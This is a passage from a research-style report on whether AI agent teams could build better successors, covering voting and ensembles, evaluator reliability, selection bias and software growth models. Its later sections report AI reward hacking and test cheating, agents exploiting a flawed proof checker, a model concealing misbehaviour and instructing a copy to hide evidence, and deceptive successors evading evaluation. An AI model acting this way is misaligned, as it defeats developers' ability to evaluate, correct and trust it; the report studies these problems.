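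The vote did worse than the average agent, which failed 36% of the tasks, because it mixed a strong model with a weak one. Among the 15 runs with Claude Sonnet, voting would have gained almost nothing, because the runs mostly failed on the same tasks. The vote would have failed 14.5% of the tasks, and the average run failed 14.7%. If each run had failed a random 14.7%, a vote of 15 would have failed fewer than one task in a thousand.

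The researchers acknowledge that this is a weak test of diversity. All the agents used models from one company, at a setting that keeps random variation low, and the kind of feedback made no detectable difference. In effect, the team had about two distinct members. The test shows that running one model many times repeats its blind spots, but not what a team of unrelated models would do.

### Whether different models fail on different tasks

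Models from different companies also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A team of the best available models may therefore be less varied than a team of mediocre ones.

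Shared mistakes can make a group's majority vote less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which suggests that a good checker could raise accuracy a lot. But some of those right answers may have been luck. If every question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

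Lucky guesses are much rarer in coding. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined the top ten systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. All ten solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks. Together they solved 449, compared with 396 for the best system alone. In pairwise comparisons of leading systems, the stronger one typically solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. If the successes had fallen at random, the figure would have been about 77%.

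Some earlier comparisons found more variety. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) describes two coding tools that ran on the same model and solved 265 and 245 of these tasks. Only 205 of the tasks were solved by both, so together the tools solved 305. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) compared a group of models of similar size. A Qwen model fixed 22 bugs that no other model in the group could fix, and a DeepSeek model fixed 19 such bugs.

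Chance could produce these counts even if the systems did not have different strengths. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, give an example in which model A has a 70% chance of solving any task and model B a 60% chance. At least one of them succeeds on 88% of tasks, 18 points more than A alone, even though A is the better choice for every task. Running A twice instead raises the figure to 91%.

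They then examined seven recent models from several companies. The best model solved 76.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while 86.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the seven. To test whether this 10-point gap required different models to be better at different tasks, they simulated models that differed only in overall ability. The simulated tasks varied in difficulty, but a stronger model was always more likely to solve a given task than a weaker one. The simulations produced gaps just as large, so the real gap could have come entirely from making more attempts at each task.

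Repeated runs allow a more direct test, though the only suitable data came from two older Llama models, each run at least four times on 522 tasks. Differences in task difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in results, and chance differences between runs for 42%. Only 4.6% came from one model being better suited to a particular task. Some surprising wins recurred more often than chance would predict, so this effect was real, but it affected only about 15 tasks. Choosing a model for each task based on its past runs gained less than a tenth of a percentage point.

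The simulations could have missed a modest amount of specialisation, and two models from one family are a poor sample of what is possible. Still, a team of different models seems to fix few more bugs than its best member could with the same number of attempts.

### Dividing the work

Best-of-k selection and voting both assume that every member attempts the whole task. A team that divides the task can produce a result that no member would have produced alone. Suppose building a successor requires both training data and training code. Agent A succeeds at the data 90% of the time and at the code 50% of the time, and agent B has the reverse success rates. If success on each part is independent, either agent alone completes the project 45% of the time. A perfect checker choosing between two complete attempts raises this to about 70%. If A does the data and B does the code, they succeed 81% of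 the time.

The advantage depends on members having different strengths and on the parts fitting together. If both agents succeed at each part 70% of the time, dividing the work leaves the success rate at 49%. If one handover in five goes wrong, the specialists' rate falls from 81% to about 65%, and they would do better to make two complete attempts. Shi and Assunção's results suggest that ready-made models differ little in which bugs they can fix, so a team may have to create specialists by training members further or giving them different tools and information.

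The theorems about selection and reused pools also assume a fixed team. A member that builds a new tool changes its own scaffold, and possibly everyone else's, so it may raise V*(W, Cᵢ). A member that trains a new model changes the weights. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' results still apply to the new team, but the ceiling is higher if the new member is better than the old ones. The results therefore do not rule out a team building its own replacement, which is the process premise 3 is meant to support.

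### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Many reports of successful teams compare several agents with one agent that did much less computing. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave the team and the single agent the same budget of thinking tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates while it reasons. Both answered questions that require several linked facts. Tran and Kiela tested five kinds of team. In one, each agent did one step and passed its result to the next. The others divided the question into parallel parts, gave agents different roles, had them debate, or chose among independent answers.

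With 500 tokens, a single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly, averaged across four models and two sets of questions. Debaters, the best kind of team, answered 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, too few for either to reason usefully, the debaters led by 37.0% to 29.0%. At all the larger budgets, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. The budgets were not perfectly equal for Google's Gemini models, which produced more visible reasoning over several short calls than in a single long call.

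Tran and Kiela explain the result with information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that the members of a team write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages based on C cannot contain more information about the answer than C does, just as a summary can't contain more than the original document. An ideal agent that sees everything therefore does at least as well as one that sees only messages.

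However, real agents often overlook things in a long context, and a team can help by filtering the material or giving each member less of it. The inequality also assumes that the messages come only from C, but a member that runs an experiment or reads another file adds information that was not in C. Even when C contains everything needed to solve a problem, an agent still has to work out the solution, as with a sudoku puzzle.

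Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested longer tasks that required agents to use tools and respond to the results. They compared a single agent with four team designs, using up to nine models and the same prompts and tools. In one design, the members worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the others, they reported to a coordinating agent, talked to one another, or did both. The best design depended heavily on the task:

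| Task | Single agent | Best team design | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

In the financial tasks, different agents could examine news, company filings and regulations at the same time. In Minecraft, a block-building game, each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which took no time, and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the discussion used up steps the team needed for the task.

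On SWE-bench Verified, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 2% to 15% in relative terms. This is the result closest to the work of AI software engineers, but it comes from only 20 tasks, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. On 20 command-line tasks, teams ranged from 2% better to 19% worse than a single agent.

Coordination took a lot of resources. By Kim and colleagues' measure, a team used 58% more than a single agent when its members worked separately, and 515% more when they both reported to a coordinator and talked to one another. Teams and single agents had the same maximum number of steps, so each team member had fewer. Mistakes also spread more easily when nobody checked the members' work. Coordination failures caused about four times as much extra effort without a coordinator's checks as with them, although the checks had a much smaller effect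 on the share of failed tasks.

Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, because there was less to gain and coordination took as much effort as before. This threshold is a rough guide, since Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. If it holds, teams will become less useful for today's tasks as models improve, but developers will also attempt harder tasks on which a single agent again scores low.

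Training a better model involves both kinds of work. Agents can test hundreds of separate ideas at once, as in the experiments in Yang's thesis. Finding out why one training run failed may require steps that each depend on the last, and a larger team could make that slower.

### Groups that share discoveries

A team can also improve its members between tasks instead of working together on each one. *Group-Evolving Agents* describes a system in which two parent agents pool their experience before each produces a child. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it keeps an archive of earlier agents. It chooses the parents by the formula

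score = α × √novelty

where α is the share of tasks an agent solves. Novelty measures how much the tasks it solves differ from those solved by the four most similar agents. An agent with a success rate of 50% and a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.20, while one with 45% and 0.25 scores 0.225. The weaker agent can therefore become a parent because it succeeds on different tasks.

Each parent shares with the other the changes it has made to its code, an attempt at a task it failed, a log of that attempt and the test result. o1 suggests changes and each agent edits its own code, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but here a discovery can pass from one line of descent to another.

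The researchers compared the group method with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents at about the same cost, roughly $13,000 per run on SWE-bench Verified. The group method's best agent solved 71.0% of the tasks, against 56.7% for the other system's best agent. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. Of nine important tools that appeared during the SWE-bench runs, the group method's best agent had eight and the other system's best agent had five. The other system had discovered the missing four in separate branches, so its best agent never received them. The group method's best agent drew on 17 earlier agents, and the other system's best agent drew on nine.

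This is good evidence that sharing can increase what a fixed number of agents produces. But the groups had only two members. The two systems also chose parents differently, so sharing may not account for the whole difference. Both systems switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the SWE-bench run, which probably explains part of the rise from a starting score of 20%. The switch does not explain the gap between them, because both switched at the same stage.

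In another test, the researchers deliberately broke an agent's code. The agent repaired itself in 1.4 rounds on average when it had a healthy partner to learn from, compared with five rounds alone. Faster repair is useful in practice, but the partner already had a working version of the broken part, so the test measured copying more than discovery.

The best agent took the benchmark alone, so the population had raised the ability of a single member. That is closer to premise 3 than a vote or a choice among finished answers. It is less certain that the population had raised the ceiling, because the experiment ended before both systems had stopped improving. With more time, the Darwin Gödel Machine might have rediscovered the missing tools in the right branch.

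### Raising the ceiling or saving time

A team of identical agents has no abilities that one of them lacks. With enough time and good notes, a single agent could do every member's job in turn. The team can still do more within a deadline, or hold more material in its members' separate contexts than one agent could use well. If time and context size are fixed, the team can therefore achieve more than one agent. If the project can run for as long as necessary and one agent can work from its notes, the team only finishes sooner. It doesn't use less computing power unless dividing the work prevents mistakes or repeated effort.

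A team of different models can go beyond its best member in a stronger sense if one model can do part of a project that the others would fail at however often they tried. Evidence from bug fixing suggests this is uncommon among general-purpose models. It may be more common in AI research, where a project can combine chip programming, statistics and knowledge of a specialised literature, but the experiments on bug fixing and question answering did not test such projects.

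A team makes a more lasting difference when it leaves behind a tool or a trained model that improves its best member. A single agent might eventually do the same, but training a successor takes so many experiments that an agent working alone could be too slow to finish. To test premise 3 directly, researchers would have to give a team and a single agent the same computing budget and deadline, then compare the models they train.

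## How a team can tell that its successor is better

A team that builds its own successors has to compare trained models in every generation. Premise 4 is that the team can tell a better successor from a worse one. The team keeps whichever successors its evaluator accepts, so if the evaluator is faulty, the team may discard a good successor or adopt a bad one, which then helps build the next successor.

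### Evaluators from proof checkers to opinions

In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from the most to the least reliable:

| Evaluator | What it offers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers | They accept only what follows from stated rules | People can state few goals precisely enough |
| Tests and other results of running code | The program either gives the expected output or doesn't | Wrong code can pass, and agents eventually exploit any fixed benchmark |
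| Learned judges, such as a second model | They can assess almost any kind of work | They are only as good as their own ability, and agents can learn to please them |
| The model's own signals, such as its confidence | They cost almost nothing | They are the easiest to exploit |

The survey finds that systems with more reliable evaluators have improved more. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind programs in which a language model proposes code and an automatic evaluator scores it, have found new mathematical constructions and faster algorithms. By contrast, in the Mirror Loop experiment, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information, and the amount of new content per round fell by 55%. A single outside check in round three raised it again. Models' opinions of their own changes are also unreliable. When Stroganov compared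 answers blind, those produced with the first prompt a model had written for itself beat those produced with no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

Learned judges agree with people about 80% of the time, but if a system optimises hard against a judge's score, the true quality of its work rises at first and then falls. Learned judges seem weakest at the judgement AI researchers need most, which is whether a research proposal is sound. In one test, twelve leading models assessed 1,099 proposals that human reviewers had rated for soundness, and the models were consistently too optimistic.

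Chen and colleagues call the link between evaluators and gains "a qualitative pattern", not a measured law. The systems they compare worked on different problems, and progress is easier to see where the measure is good. ELITE is a partial exception. It selected changes without a benchmark and still did better on new tasks than rivals guided by test results, though the rivals' test of 60 tasks may have been too small to guide them well.

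### How small a gain a test can detect

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 500 tasks. Its score varies by chance, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. For the difference between two such agents, the standard error is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 points. If one agent is really 2 points better, it will still come out behind in about a quarter of comparisons. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it to 1 point takes about 5,000 tasks.

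Giving both agents the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because only the tasks that one solves and the other fails affect the difference between their scores. If they differ on 20% of the tasks, the standard error of that difference is 2 percentage points with 500 tasks and 1 point with 2,000. Small gains are worth detecting because, as Genewein and colleagues note, most improvement in the efficiency of AI algorithms has come from many small changes added together.

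An unchanged model can also get different results when it is tested again. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the same model twice on 200 maths problems, at a setting that should make its answers repeatable. On the second run, it solved 6 problems it had failed on the first and failed 9 it had solved. Most such changes came from the way servers process several requests together. In another test, the model attempted 25 competition problems 128 times each and never solved any of them. In the next 128 attempts at each, it solved 7 of them at least once.

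Averaging 128 attempts per problem reduced the number of apparent changes in the first test from 15 to one. Xu and colleagues could still detect real gains with controls of this kind. Training on a stronger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, while three forms of self-training improved results on at most 2.

### The bias from choosing a winner

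Choosing the best of many candidates adds a further error, because the winner's score tends to overstate its true success rate. Suppose a team builds 50 variants of an agent, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests them on 500 tasks. The highest of the 50 scores is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will appear to solve about 55% of tasks. If the variants attempt the same tasks and any two get different results on only 20% of them, the bias falls to about 3 percentage points.

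A loop that tests one change at a time has the same problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, consider a loop that tries 99 changes with no real effect and keeps each one that beats the highest score so far. The first change has a 1 in 2 chance of setting a record, the next has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on down to 1 in 100. On average, the loop keeps about four of the 99 changes. With 500 tasks, its reported score would rise by about 5.6 points, though the rise would be smaller if the versions shared many chance errors.

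Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this bias in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were classifying questions and bank customers' messages, and solving school maths problems. In each generation, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test items. Hu and Tang then scored the final version on 600 other items. With 16 test items, the loop's own score was 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points too high. After the first generation, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements. In a similar experiment in *PACE* (2026), 30 to 100% of the accepted edits brought no improvement on 120 fresh problems when the loop kept every apparent gain.

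Hu and Tang tried three rules that required stronger evidence before accepting a change, but none beat the simple rule over whole runs. On question classification, a standard significance test rejected so many useful changes that the final gain was 7 to 12 points smaller. A larger test set raised the real gain on that task, from 13.7 to 24.2 points in one model, but not on maths. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The experiments did not include coding agents, whose results vary more from run to run and so may have a larger bias.

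Many published gains probably contain some of this bias. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursive self-improvement. About 60% tested the result on tasks not used in selection, and 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and tested each result. An AI assistant did much of the classification. In a random sample that people checked, the shares were only 45% and 14%.

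A rising score also can't show that a successor is better at building successors. Suppose any improver would add 1 point to system A and 8 points to system B. If the old improver worked on A and the new one on B, the new one would look far better even though the two were equally good. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that only 4 of the 26 studies claiming a better improver avoided this problem by giving the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget. One of them, MetaRSI, reported a gain of 7.2 points with the new improver and 4.9 with the old. The 2.3-point difference is encouraging, but confirming it would take a large test.

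### Passing tests without doing the work

More tasks won't help if agents can pass the tests without doing the intended work. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this in 30 programming projects, from a small file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. A hidden set of tests combines the features in ways that the specification already requires. For a database, a visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. A correct program passes both sets, so the researchers measure

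gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Every model came close to full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests differed widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap entirely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three of the search methods tested. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

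In one run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search replaced it with a fake that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but failed when combined. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving its purpose, but much of the gap looks like ordinary failure to build a difficult program. In either case, a team that chose its successor by the visible score could choose the wrong one.

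Even an outside evaluator can struggle to interpret such behaviour. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of leading AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

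| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Only 5 of the test's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to the technology news site The Decoder. If a rival model had a time horizon of 20 hours, which model scored higher would depend on the choice of rule.

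METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Faulty tests and small experiments

Some evaluators give misleading results even without cheating. When some of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, an agent can get full marks only by reproducing the mistakes. Limits on answer length can also distort a comparison. In one test by Xu and colleagues, the most effective training method looked the most destructive because the limit cut off the model's answers.

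Small training experiments are a less direct evaluator, because a team uses them to predict which method will work in a large training run. The prediction can be wrong, as it was for the method that Anthropic's agents found for learning from a weaker model's judgements. Genewein and colleagues note that forecasts based on smaller models have worked remarkably well within one family of models but have failed in other settings.

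A team can reduce the risk that a method fails at full scale by testing it at several sizes. If the method adds 4 points to a small model's score, 2 points at ten times the size and 1 point at a hundred times, its benefit may almost vanish in the full run. But each larger test costs much more, and the team must still predict the result of the full run from smaller ones. That prediction is likely to be too high, because the method that looks best among 50 small experiments has probably also had some luck. A large run is usually too expensive to repeat, so the team may never learn how much of its result was due to chance.

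### How errors pass to later generations

An evaluator's error can persist across generations of models. If a judge prefers long answers, the loop keeps changes that make answers longer. Training a successor on the approved answers builds this preference into its weights, and the successor may then favour long answers when it judges the next generation. Chen and colleagues' survey concludes that training loops pass on bias as efficiently as ability. In particular, a model that rewards its own confident answers reinforces the mistakes it is most sure about.

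A second judge may not reveal the problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show that, apart from random error, an independent check overstates the true gain by

λ × (b_final − b_start)

where b is the undeserved part of the first judge's score and λ is the extent to which the second judge shares the bias. If ten accepted changes each add half a point of undeserved score, b rises by 5 points. With λ = 0.6, the check overstates the gain by 3 points. A judge from another company doesn't guarantee a low λ. In one experiment, a model's judge accepted more and more of its answers while their true accuracy stayed the same, and judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers.

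Errors about a successor's aims may be harder to correct than errors about its ability. If a team overrates a successor's engineering, the faults will eventually show up in its code. But a successor that pursues something other than what its developers intended could do excellent work on every test. If the team rejects every candidate that shows signs of deception, the remaining candidates include those that don't deceive and those that deceive without being caught, and the test results look the same for both. If an undetected deceiver becomes an evaluator, it may approve successors with similar aims.

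METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible cheating and concealment partly reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR's concern is that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and in a team of agents that copy could be the evaluator.

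METR credits OpenAI with not training the model's written reasoning to look acceptable, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR adds that an ordinary test before release cannot show whether a model has become safer or only better at evading monitoring. Outside evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell the difference.

### The evaluation problem

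Genewein and colleagues regard the Evaluation Problem, the lack of fast and reliable measures of general ability above human level, as unsolved. Such measures would also have to check that the system remained safe. Strong agents soon score near the maximum on a fixed benchmark. Automated tests mainly cover behaviour that their designers expected, so a large group of agents under pressure to raise a score may find behaviour that the tests cannot assess.

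One proposal is to create tests automatically. For example, some agents could set problems for others to solve, or systems could compete directly. But nobody knows how to choose a finite set of such tests that measures general ability. A second proposal is to judge systems by their progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery. Large discoveries are rare, so this feedback would be slow and noisy.

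The problem is less severe for narrower goals. A person doesn't have to play chess better than two programs to see which one wins, and a proof checker can verify a proof that no person could have found. A team that only wants faster training code can time the code and check that its results are unchanged. There is no comparable test for a better AI researcher, because it may take months to find out whether a research question was a good choice.

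### Possible solutions and their costs

Hidden tests are the most direct answer to gaming, since agents cannot fit their work to tests they never see. Someone has to write the tests and keep them secret, which is difficult if the agents being tested also write them. Once a team uses the results to choose between candidates, the results carry the same bias as any other selection score, so a long series of generations needs a steady supply of new tasks. If each run of a task costs $20, comparing two agents on 5,000 tasks costs $200,000.

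Making the visible tests harder is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap on the database project fell from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler project it grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. The added tests seemed to help when the agent could already do the work but lacked the right feedback.

Formal proof avoids the uncertainty of testing, but only for goals that people can state exactly. Agents might prove that a repair to a critical program preserves its required behaviour, but no one has defined "a better AI researcher" precisely enough to prove that a successor is one. The software that checks proofs can also contain bugs. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the checker that gave it credit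 for problems it had not solved, and others soon exploited it too. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating.

Real-world results are harder to fake over a long period. Google has used AlphaEvolve's discoveries in its own data centres, where an algorithm that doesn't work would waste resources. But a company can collect such evidence only after it puts a successor to use, and other changes may explain the result. A three-month trial of each successor would allow only four generations a year. Shorter trials would allow more, but they might miss rare or delayed failures.

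A team could improve its evaluators along with its agents. Researchers already train better judges and let agents revise their own marking criteria. But if the judge changes between rounds, a rising score may only mean that the judge now gives higher marks for the same work. Of the 90 systems that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, 14 changed their own evaluators, and 8 of those had no fixed outside reference. The Red Queen Gödel Machine tests each replacement judge against fixed objective results or human labels, and it did better with evolving judges than with frozen ones on the same budget. These tests protect against a worse judge only where the reference answers are reliable. As agents take on work that people cannot assess, human labels will become less useful for checking the next judge.

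## Whether each generation speeds up the next

A team that always recognised a better successor could still make less progress with each generation. Premise 5 is that a better engineer speeds up the next improvement by more than rising difficulty and cost slow it down. Economists have studied these opposing effects in other industries, and their growth models make the premise precise enough to compare with data.

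### A model of software progress

Let A be the level of AI software, which includes training methods, data and scaffolds. A doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI work. The model describes the proportional growth rate of A, the percentage by which software improves per month or year.

Suppose at first that this rate depends only on research labour, L. Extra researchers speed up progress, but usually less than in proportion, because some repeat one another's work. The rate is then proportional to L^λ, where λ is usually below 1. If λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^0.7 ≈ 1.6 times as fast.

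Improvements also get harder to find as software gets better, and a second exponent, β, measures how quickly. If β = 1, the same researchers progress half as fast once the software is twice as good. Together,

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from this model, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

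With a fixed human staff, L stays constant and growth slows as A rises. Now suppose that AI researchers do all the work on a fixed number of chips. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so L is proportional to A. Replacing L with A gives

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

where k is another constant. The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, therefore shows which way progress goes. It accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

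Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the next three would take the following times:

| λ (equal to r when β = 1) | Each doubling compared with the last | Months for the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4 |
| 1.0 | The same | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 |

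In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. Any number of doublings would take no more than 1 ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7 times as long as the first, or a little under eight years.

The ratio r shows whether doublings speed up or slow down, but not by how much. A λ of 1.2 is unusual because it means that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the whole series takes about 15 times as long as the first doubling. Forethought ignores duplicated work in its examples by setting λ to 1. With r = 0.7, each of its doublings therefore takes 35% longer than the last, rather than 23% as in the table.

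No real process can follow the accelerating curve to its end, because infinitely many doublings would require infinitely efficient software. Some parts of the software have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Other parts may have much more room, but building and testing each generation still takes time. As Genewein and colleagues note, growth of this type in finite systems usually bends into an S-curve well before it reaches infinity. Nobody knows where AI research would reach that bend.

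A process with r below 1 can also make a lot of progress before it slows down. In an example from Forethought, the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the history of human research. If software has grown at a steady rate, the increase in research labour must have just offset the increase in difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Software then grows r times as fast as research labour. The estimate requires only those two growth rates, but both are hard to measure.

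Forethought collected estimates for several fields. Most come from the research group Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for optimising plans) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
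| Algorithms of all kinds | About 4 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these fields and gives it a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. That estimate concerns the computing power needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to use one. The figure for all algorithms is the roughest, and comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

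Headcounts also leave out growth in computing power. Suppose that software triples every year while the number of researchers doubles and the computing power for experiments triples. Counting only the researchers gives r = ln 3 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.6. If computing power accounts for half of the research effort, effort has grown faster than the headcount, and r falls to about 1.2. After automation on a fixed number of chips, only the labour half can grow, which reduces r to about 0.6. The same history can therefore support a forecast of acceleration (r above 1) or of a slowdown (r below 1).

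Forethought tried to allow for this. It first raised its estimate to between 1 and 4, because the efficiency data omit most gains from fine-tuning and scaffolds and most new abilities. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which computing power stops growing. Both adjustments rest largely on judgement, and the final range is consistent with progress either speeding up or slowing down.

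### Forethought's simulations

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) contains simulations of the period after AI takes over all of a company's AI research. At the start, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. They are as capable as the person they replace and think 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. Its computing power stays fixed. The simulations draw at random from ranges for three main quantities:

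- Software progress at first becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8.
- r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance of being above 1.
- Software can become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before it reaches its limit.

In the simulations, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If it starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings. Progress would therefore accelerate until software was between 10 and about 460 times more efficient, and then slow down.

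The results give the chance of compressing several years of AI progress, at its recent pace, into a short period:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Much of the 60% does not depend on acceleration. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so if software improved at eight times its old rate for a year, without speeding up any further, it would produce four years' worth of overall progress. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, which wrote mostly incoherent text, from the model behind the first ChatGPT.

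The simulations assume that people never pause the work to understand it or check its safety, and that no new approach to AI changes the trend. The estimated distance to the limit is partly guesswork. Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers. It is more confident that progress could easily be three times as fast for a year but would not be thirty times as fast without a radically new approach.

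### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and the researchers spend 20 of them waiting for experiments that AI cannot shorten. If AI does the other 80 days of work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of 3.6 times. If AI does that work a hundred times as fast, the speed-up is 4.8 times. The speed-up can never exceed five times, because the 20 days of waiting remain.

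Researchers might shorten the wait by choosing experiments more carefully, in which case extra thinking partly replaces computing power. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour, L, and computing power, C, have equal weight, a standard formula for total research input is

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = √(L × C). The table shows the effect of 900 times as much labour with no extra computing power.

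| σ | Increase in total research input |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (each input needs the other) | 2 times |
| 1 | 30 times |
| 2 (one input easily replaces the other) | About 240 times |

With σ = 0.5, even infinite labour could at most double the research input. Forethought's simulations use σ = 1, and their results depend heavily on this choice.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that when computing power becomes cheaper relative to salaries, companies that can easily substitute it for researchers should buy much more of it per researcher. They fitted two versions of the model, but Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One unresolved question is whether experiments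 have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, computing power that was once enough for a hundred useful experiments may later be enough for only a few.

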